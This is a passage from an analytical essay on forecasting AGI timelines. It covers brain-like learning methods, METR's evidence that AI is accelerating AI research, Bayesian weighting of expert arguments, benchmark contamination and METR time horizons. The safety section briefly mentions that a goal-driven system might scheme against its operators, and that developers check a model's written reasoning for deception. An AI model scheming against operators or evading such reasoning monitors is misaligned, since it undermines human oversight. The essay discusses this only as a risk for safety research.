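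Byrnes expects a brain-like system to become superhuman soon after it becomes useful. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates text by people who already know things. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for a long time because language models would be better at anything useful. Byrnes thinks that any obstacle that could stop it from becoming superhuman would also have stopped it from becoming useful. Once it was useful, its developers would have little left to solve, and they could make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

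Byrnes also expects it to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. A reader of his essay objected that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would need 100 terabytes at one byte each. That is about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. He could reply that a machine need not store a number for every connection, but nobody knows how little storage would be enough.

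The argument from genes is also weaker than it looks. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far more than the few thousand lines of code that can hold the core of a program for training a language model. So a design could fit into the genome and still contain hundreds of separate tricks that researchers would have to discover one at a time.

Another objection is that somebody usually has a partial version of a powerful method that is worth money, and that investors notice, before anyone has a complete version. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs with huge commercial value are rare, but gives the nuclear chain reaction as a possible exception. He asks his critics what would slow progress on a brain-like system after it became useful. They could reasonably answer that many small obstacles may slow it, as they have with most machines.

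Events have also weakened one of Byrnes's premises. He wrote that imitation gives language models a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it is unclear how to improve them beyond it. In the same essay, he cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize, and Claude has since helped to prove it. Byrnes may still be right that a better method exists, but language models have turned out to be less limited than he expected.

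### Less warning, and less useful safety research

Even if Byrnes's numbers are far too low, a new method could arrive with less warning than bigger language models would. Governments and evaluators mostly watch a few companies with huge data centres. If a method needed only a few graphics cards, tens of thousands of groups could use it, and nobody would have a list of them. LeCun's approach would probably give more warning, since it improves gradually with scale.

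Much current safety research also depends on features that a new method might lack. Developers look for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning, which works only if the system reasons in words. Tests before release would be less reliable if the system kept learning afterwards. Byrnes thinks a system that learned by pursuing goals, with little imitation of people, would be more likely to scheme against its operators.

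Some safety work would carry over to a new method. Restricting a system's internet access does not depend on how the system works inside, and researchers could adapt some methods for reading a network's internal activity to another kind of network. The new method might also be an addition to language models, such as a better form of memory, in which case more of the existing safety research would apply. An insufficiency argument therefore gives safety researchers a reason to study other kinds of AI as well.

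### Can language models invent their replacement?

The strongest sceptical reply is that AGI only seems close because language models have improved so fast. If they are a dead end, their progress is little evidence of when somebody will find the right method, and neuroscientists have studied the brain for over a century without finding it. Language models could not help much either, because inventing a new method requires the originality they are supposed to lack.

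This reply is right that a sceptic should not borrow dates from the trend in language models. But AI can speed up a search without having the decisive idea. Let h be the share of research time spent on work that only people can do, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The whole search then speeds up by:

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people must do 20% of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast, and a discovery that would have taken 20 years takes under six. If people must do 90% of the work, because progress depends mostly on someone having the right idea, the same discovery still takes about 18 years.

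Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth for a new learning method. One reason to favour the lower share is that ideas in machine learning are fairly easy to test. A researcher can train a small network with the new method and measure how well it does, and language models have been most successful in fields with checks like that. However, methods that work in small networks sometimes fail in large ones.

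Computing has also become cheap, regardless of what happens to language models. In 2025, a training run that used very roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000. In 1990, researchers with a correct theory of the brain could not have tested it at full scale.

Experts disagree about how far AI's help with research will go. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who think fully automated AI research is on the way and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Byrnes is in the second group and compares language models to search engines, which help researchers without replacing them.

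### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

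That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models scored worse than they should have, which would exaggerate Anthropic's recent gain. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

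METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

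Doubling the rate of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Suppose that half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computers for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each:

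rate of improvement ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, a threefold improvement therefore requires nine times as much work. Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates about ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

The estimate is very sensitive to METR's result. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the same calculation gives about three times as much work. Self-reports are weak evidence for the higher figure. In an early-2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

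By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research, and said that some parts were becoming automated while people remained involved. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

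These statements are compatible if "recursive self-improvement" just means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, as the article describes it. AI could then contribute a lot to each new model without changing the overall pace much, for instance because progress would otherwise have slowed. The company also benefits from both statements, since reporting no acceleration spares it some difficult questions and describing rapid progress in an interview impresses customers. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so his remark is a poor reason to overrule the October report.

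METR's assessment deserves more weight than either statement because outsiders carried it out with access to internal data. It is good evidence that progress at one leading company has sped up and that AI is probably the main cause, but poor evidence of exactly how many times faster it has become. Google's report is a reason not to assume that the same has happened everywhere.

Neither assessment measured whether AI brings a new method closer. Anthropic's index would rise just as fast if AI were only helping engineers refine language models, and a company making rapid progress with one method has less reason to look for another. Someone who thinks a new method is needed should therefore shorten their estimate of the wait by less than METR's factor of two, unless they also think most of the remaining work is the kind AI already does well.

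## How much should such an argument move a forecast?

An assessor who finds an insufficiency argument half convincing has to decide how far to change her timeline. She can list the rival hypotheses about what general intelligence requires, estimate the chance of AGI by a given date under each, and multiply each chance by the probability of its hypothesis. Adding up the results gives her forecast:

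P(AGI by T) = sum over hypotheses of [P(hypothesis) × P(AGI by T, given the hypothesis)]

### A worked example

The numbers in this example, for the end of 2035, are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digital computer can do it | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| General intelligence needs a body | 8% | 0.15 | 1.2% |
| It needs a new method | 40% | 0.50 | 20% |
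| Current methods suffice | 50% | 0.80 | 40% |
| Total | 100% | | 61% |

The hypotheses must not overlap, so the view that AGI needs both a body and a new method counts under whichever would take longer. The table has no row for the argument about meaning because developers no longer train their models on text alone. The chance in the last row is below 1 because current methods might suffice but need more computing power than anyone will have by 2035. The 0.50 for a new method comes from the waiting-time formula, applied over nine years to an advance as big as the transformer.

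A sceptic might choose weights of 5%, 15%, 60% and 20% instead. She gives current methods only one chance in five, but her total is still 48% because somebody may find the new method in time.

Now suppose that a new method would probably take much longer, so that the third row gets 0.10 instead of 0.50. The waiting-time formula gives a similar figure, 13%, for an advance as big as the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. Both totals fall:

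| | New method fairly quick (0.50) | New method slow (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 61% | 45% |
| Sceptical weights | 48% | 24% |

Adopting the sceptic's weights but still expecting a quick search lowers the forecast from 61% to 48%, while keeping the original weights but assuming a slow search lowers it from 61% to 45%. The assumed delay can therefore matter as much as doubts about whether current methods are sufficient.

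When an argument moves weight from "current methods suffice" to "it needs a new method", the forecast falls by:

weight moved × (0.80 − chance of AGI if it needs a new method)

Each ten points of weight lower the forecast by three points if the search is quick and by seven if it is slow. An assessor who moved the whole 50% would still forecast 46% if the search is quick, but only 10% if it is slow.

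Sarma and colleagues describe two groups of people who think scaling is not enough. One expects targeted improvements to bring AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the other expects a more radical change to take until the 2050s or later. An assessor who divided the third row equally between them might use chances of 0.35 and 0.05, which average 0.20 and would make the first total 49%. But those dates are each group's beliefs, so they are not independent evidence about the wait.

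### How one number spoiled a good forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" report was a more elaborate calculation of this type. She made five guesses at how much computation it would take to train AGI, based on quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and weighted each one. She then estimated when developers would be able to afford that much computation. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

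Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), considers Cotra's forecast about twenty years too late. The main error was in the growth of effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods that use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. The weights on the different guesses mattered little, because the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the result.

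Most of this error came from the efficiency of methods, which Cotra had said was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. An assessor can look for such weak points by changing one input at a time to see which changes the total most. In the example above, that input is the chance of finding a new method in time, which usually gets much less attention than whether AI needs a new method.

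Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticised Cotra's forecast for a different reason. He expected AGI sooner than she did, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better in the meantime. The mixture includes both routes, so its total does not fall sharply when one of them looks doubtful.

### Changing the weights with evidence

Bayes' rule tells the assessor how to change her weights when she learns something new. For two rival hypotheses, its odds form is:

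new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Even odds and a likelihood ratio of 3 give new odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

In a 2025 survey, experts estimated how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put this at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. If AI does solve one by then, the likelihood ratio between the two groups will be 0.81/0.30, or 2.7, and someone who had trusted them equally should give the first group's view of AI and mathematics a probability of 73%. The ratio for their views on AGI should be smaller, since a person can expect AI to prove theorems soon and still think that general intelligence is far off.

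Track records enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose a sceptic predicts that models will fail a certain task. If AGI needs a new method, they have a 30% chance of succeeding at it, and if current methods suffice, they have a 90% chance. When a model succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of current methods. Three such failed predictions give:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Even odds would become 27 to 1, or 96%. But this multiplication is valid only if the three results are independent, given each hypothesis.

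Real failures often share a cause. Gary Marcus's question about clothes at the dry cleaner's, Yann LeCun's about an object on a pushed table, and Bender and Koller's about the bear all depended on the assumption that a network could not learn everyday facts about the world from text. After models had answered one of these questions, success on the others was much less surprising, even to someone who thought AGI needed a new method. The correct calculation asks how much each result adds to the earlier ones. If the second and third results have ratios of only 1.2 and 1.1 once the first is known, the total is:

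3 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 4

Even odds then become a probability of 80%. With the sceptical weights and a quick search, a ratio of 27 in favour of current methods over each rival hypothesis would raise the chance of AGI by 2035 from 48% to 75%, while a ratio of 4 would raise it only to 60%.

Failed forecasts by people who expect current methods to reach AGI should be treated the same way. Several people wrongly forecast AGI for 2025, but they shared much of the same optimism about the same models, so their forecasts should count as little more than one failure. That failure is also weak evidence against current methods, because AGI was very unlikely to arrive in 2025 even if those methods will produce it in 2032. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

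No predictions follow from some arguments, so their likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens. Bender's description of language models as stochastic parrots is one example, and the scaling view is another if its defenders call every successful technique an incremental improvement. When someone says after a result that it fits their view, the assessor should ask what probability they would have given it beforehand, and should give the view no credit if it would have fitted the opposite result equally well.

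### When a proof of impossibility may be wrong

An assessor who put all her weight on the first row would have a forecast of zero, and no evidence could ever change it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an argument should never have that effect. Let X be an event and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then:

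P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They wrote this with physics experiments in mind. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of flawed reasoning.

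A proof of impossibility says that P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded from their theorem about learning from data that a human-like AI was astronomically unlikely in the coming decades. Imagine a reader in 2024 who was 90% sure that this argument was sound, and who would otherwise have put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60%. Her forecast should have been:

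0 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%

That probability is low, but far from negligible for a possible catastrophe. If she then read Guerzhoy's objection and reduced her confidence in the argument to 5%, her forecast would rise to 57%. The theorem had passed peer review, so even a published proof can deserve considerable doubt.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong:

- **The background theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.
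- **The model.** The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The probability that the whole argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculation is correct. A reader might be 98% sure of the conjectures behind van Rooij and colleagues' theorem and 98% sure of the derivation. But if she thinks there is only a 5% chance that their mathematical problem is an adequate model of learning human behaviour, the probability that the whole argument is sound is slightly less than 5%, and checking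 the algebra again would hardly change it.

Even careful work contains errors surprisingly often. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. An American particle collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in an argument for its safety. Philosophical arguments like the Chinese room deserve more doubt, because experts have disagreed about them for decades and nobody can check them by experiment.

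Several independent arguments for the same conclusion support it more strongly than one does. If three independent arguments each had a 20% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A sceptic could therefore have a fairly strong case even if no single argument were convincing. But the arguments about bodies, meaning and novelty overlap, since all of them suggest that training on recorded data leaves out something essential. They also support different conclusions, so the assessor cannot simply combine their probabilities in this way.

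The 2% weight in the first row of the example is the assessor's probability that the impossibility argument is sound, so it already includes this discount. If she also raised the zero in that row to allow for mistakes, she would count the same doubt twice.

### The same discount for trends

Ord and colleagues point out that their formula lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones, and this applies to forecasts that extend a trend. The evaluator METR measures how long a human professional would take to do the programming tasks that AI can complete half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Nine more years at that rate would multiply it by about 44,000, so a system that can now handle a one-day task would then handle one that takes a person more than 170 years.

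Someone who trusts the trend might conclude that AGI by 2035 is 95% likely. But that figure assumes that the trend will continue and that it measures the right thing. Developers could run short of money, electricity or ideas, or a system could manage enormous programming jobs and still be poor at work whose results are hard to check. If the assessor gives the extrapolation a 70% chance of being sound, and AGI a 30% chance if it is not, the forecast becomes:

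0.95 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 76%

The discount lowers the believer's estimate by 19 points, whereas it raised the estimate of the reader who was 90% sure of the impossibility proof by only six. The believer's estimate changes more because she doubts her argument more in this example, and because the alternative is further from her original estimate.

### Whose opinion should count?

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. How much this should raise the weight on the sceptical hypotheses depends on how much more probable such a result was if the doubters were right than if they were wrong, so the 76% should not be used directly as the weight. Suppose a large majority of doubters was 80% likely if current methods are insufficient, and 50% likely even if they suffice, since most respondents were academics and many have spent their careers on other approaches.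 The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which would lower the forecast in the first example from 61% to 57%. A ratio of 5 would lower it to 49%, so the survey matters more to someone who thinks researchers would probably have recognised a sufficient method.

Expert doubt has also persisted despite the progress of 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says that in November, Stanford University's long-running study of AI reported that scaling was hitting limits. The study is further evidence for the sceptics, but it is not independent of the AAAI survey, because many of the experts read the same papers and talk to each other.

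It is also unclear which kind of expert to trust. AI researchers know the systems but have no special training in forecasting, while for superforecasters it is usually the other way round. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each group should get on AGI. An assessor can run the calculation separately with each group's estimates and see whether her decision changes. If it doesn't, she doesn't have to choose between the groups.

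When experts disagree, their reasons are more useful than the number on each side. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what would happen next and why, and rarely about current facts. LeCun, for example, expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says there would be no second chance after a failure. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, but the finding suggests that knowing more about today's models does not by itself improve someone's forecast.

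People on both sides have incentives that make their statements less informative. An AI company that is raising money benefits if investors think AGI is close. A researcher with a rival method benefits if they think language models are a dead end, and a well-known critic would find it embarrassing to change his mind. If a chief executive would predict AGI within five years 95% of the time when it is that close and 90% of the time when it isn't, her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and should barely change a forecast. It is still very slight evidence that AGI is close, though people who dismiss such predictions as hype sometimes treat them as evidence that it is far off.

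Companies' spending is better evidence than their statements, though by less than one might expect. The largest technology firms spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues note that a firm might invest heavily without expecting AGI soon, because losing the race to a competitor would be disastrous.

### Are these numbers falsely precise?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are guesses that look like measurements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts. Nobody has comparable data or theory for human extinction caused by AI. In a 2022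 tournament, high estimates of this risk from AI experts were at least a hundred times as large as low estimates from superforecasters, even after months of discussion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not help much. Someone who never gives any event less than a 1% chance will greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this reliably with a common scoring rule. The objection also applies to the discount for flawed arguments, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, and the 70% in the example about trends was a guess. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than somebody's hunch.

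These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for the chance of extinction. They apply less strongly to the chance of AGI by 2035, because that chance is not tiny and the forecast can be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestone is clearly defined. They add that forecasters often get a clear definition by choosing a narrow milestone, such as passing certain exams, that has little relevance to policy.

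The main reply is that a government that does nothing about AGI is acting as if its probability were low, even if it refuses to give a number. The philosopher Huw Price makes this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by comparing AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough estimates from experts. Alexander adds that uncertainty is not a reason to assume that everything will be fine, since a forecast can be wrong in either direction.

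Words can also mislead more than numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how much information such vagueness loses. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics from 1,832 people and rounded them to imitate vaguer language. The average Brier score got 31% worse with two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", 12% worse with three, and about 2% worse with seven. Even untrained people working alone lost accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to two or three categories.

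However, the forecasters made these predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. The study therefore shows that rough estimates of unusual events can be informative, but not that this remains true nine years ahead. The small loss with seven categories also suggests that the difference between 61% and 58% means very little.

An assessor can take the objection seriously by reporting a range and the assumptions behind it. In the worked example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 ranges from about a quarter to three fifths, depending on how much she doubts current methods and how long she thinks a replacement would take. A critic can then say which assumption he rejects and substitute his own. If she had written only that AGI was "unlikely", readers could not have told whether she meant 24% or 48%.

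## What observations would tell the two views apart?

An observation helps an assessor choose between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a new model gets a higher score on a well-known programming test. A believer in scaling might have called this 98% likely, and a sceptic who has watched scores rise for years might have said 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which would raise an assessor's confidence in the scaling view from 50% to just under 51%. Sarma and colleagues note that people on both sides expect test scores to keep rising. An assessor learns more from results that one side considers likely and the other unlikely.

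### Why public test scores are weak evidence

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. It asks a model to repair 500 real problems from open-source software, and the software's own tests decide whether each repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. A programmer who repaired everything correctly might therefore score only 84%, and a model that scored higher might have done so partly because it had seen the answers.

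OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official repairs from memory. The problems and their solutions were on the public internet, so they had ended up in the training data. If a model can solve a share *a* of new questions, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test, its score will be:

score = a(1 − c) + c

A model that can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised 20% of the answers scores 68%, eight points higher than it would without memorisation. Outsiders can rarely measure the memorised share, *c*, but they sometimes find evidence of memorisation. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed an answer option from multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time.

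Landgrebe and Smith use these faults to argue against people who think high scores show general ability. They compare scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit leaks, although they accept that its tasks are also longer and harder. But leaked answers raise a score and tests that reject correct repairs lower it, so a faulty test is poor evidence for either side. The audit removes some evidence for the scaling view but provides none against it.

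### Rules for a fair test

The questions should be secret, even from the model's developer. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced the score of its model o3.

People should take the same test as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the AI failed because of a weakness of AI or just because the task is hard.

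The two sides should also agree on what counts as success before anyone runs the test, and write down how likely they think it is. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence show how to make a vague idea precise enough to forecast. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that if the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. No company will run that experiment, and she calls the threshold arbitrary, but the definition lets two people find out whether they disagree. For her forecasts about specific tasks, she generally allows the AI a computing budget similar to what a person would charge, which avoids later disputes about whether a very expensive success counts.

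Finally, both sides should specify which methods count as current. Suppose that in 2028 a system learns on the job by rewriting some of its parameters every night. A believer would call this an incremental improvement, and a sceptic would call it the missing method. They could agree now that pretraining, reinforcement learning, written reasoning, tools and saved notes are current, and that rewriting parameters during use is new. The 2028 system would then support the sceptic's claim that AI needed a new method, but refute any prediction that finding one would take decades.

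Even under these rules, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a failure may be due to a poor set-up. For example, scores on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

### Seven tests

The thresholds in the last column are suggestions, and the two sides might prefer others.

| Test | If current methods suffice | If a new method is needed | Evidence by December 2026 | What would settle it |
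|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning on the job | A system with notes and regular retraining improves for months | It levels off early and repeats old mistakes | Notes support hours of learning; evidence over months is thin | Systems improve as much as new employees do over six months, in jobs without a public manual |
| Learning a physical skill in hours | A robot learns an unfamiliar skill about as fast as a person | It needs far more practice, or a much better sense of touch | Robots fold laundry after long training; none copes with an ordinary cluttered home | A robot learns unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar homes with under ten hours' practice at each |
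| Tasks without an automatic check | Gains follow those in programming, perhaps with a delay | The gap stays or widens | Mixed: models are getting better at designing evaluations, but grade philosophical arguments worse than people | Models match experts in blind grading across several fields they did not train for |
| Learning from little data | The practice needed for a new skill keeps falling | It stays thousands of times what a person needs | Models learn small games quickly, but no large unfamiliar skill | A model learns a poorly documented profession from as many cases as a trainee sees |
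| Much larger training runs | Gains reach unfamiliar and messy tasks | Test scores rise, but models stay brittle elsewhere | One large run brought a jump in benchmark scores | Secret, unfamiliar tasks, before and after a $10 billion run |
| Length of tasks done unaided | Length keeps doubling, in messy work too | Growth stops, or continues only in software | About a working week in software; much less in companies' own work | Months-long projects that nobody can divide into short independent pieces |
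| Reliability | Odd failures become steadily rarer | Some persist however large the model | Near the limit of their ability, models always fail some tasks | 99% success on hundreds of varied, secret tasks |

Continued failure would support the sceptics only if developers had seriously tried, and it would be stronger evidence the longer it lasted. Failure at the physical test would also be weak evidence about whether AI can do office work or research.

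Searle's Chinese room, biological naturalism, the Gödel argument and the phrase "stochastic parrot", as Bender now explains it, are compatible with either success or failure in all seven rows. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem implies that machines will fail to behave like people once situations become complex enough, but it doesn't establish how complex that is. Success at open-ended work would count against Landgrebe and Smith, who would expect machines to fail at it however long developers kept trying. LeCun's argument makes predictions mainly about physical skills and learning from little data.

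### How long a task can AI do?

The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a logistic curve relates the system's success to the length of the task. The curve has this form:

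P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a system with a five-hour horizon might take only one hour to finish a task that takes a person five.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR then began to run out of hard tasks and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Sarma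 and colleagues suggest that anyone with a long timeline should reconsider it once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. At the current rate, a one-week horizon would reach three weeks in about six months.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If b is 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. To reach 99% on 40-hour tasks, its horizon would have to double 6.6 more times, which would take two years at the current rate. Nobody has checked the curve at 99%. If the true failure rate were 1%, a system would complete 300 tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time, so an evaluator needs roughly 300 varied tasks to distinguish a 99% success rate from a higher one.

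Retrying a failed task helps less than the 50% figure suggests. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed are the most relevant to the sceptic's view. If later models solve nearly all of them, those failures were not caused by a limit of the method.

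### How far to trust the time horizon

The time horizon of any particular model is very uncertain. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake and reports that correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long and their topics were public, so a developer could have raised its result, perhaps by accident, by training on similar problems.

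The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

But a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

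Very long tasks raise another problem, which is that many of them may be collections of shorter tasks. Cotra points out that a primary-school test with a hundred questions is a hundred thirty-second tasks, and that many software projects of several months may be similar. If so, a system that can reliably do two weeks' work might complete a year-long project by dividing it among copies of itself, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without any new ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A sceptic who wants to test whether AI can sustain a long line of thought should choose tasks that are hard to divide, such as a difficult proof.

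METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human completion times come from people who had never seen the code before. An employee who knew the code well might be several times faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolated horizons are estimates from general benchmark scores, so the extrapolation, rather than METR's tasks, may explain some of the gap. But according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees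 than on METR's original ones.

The doubling is evidence against sceptics who expected accumulating errors to stop AI from doing long software tasks, but much weaker evidence against those who expected AI to master software and struggle with everything else.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

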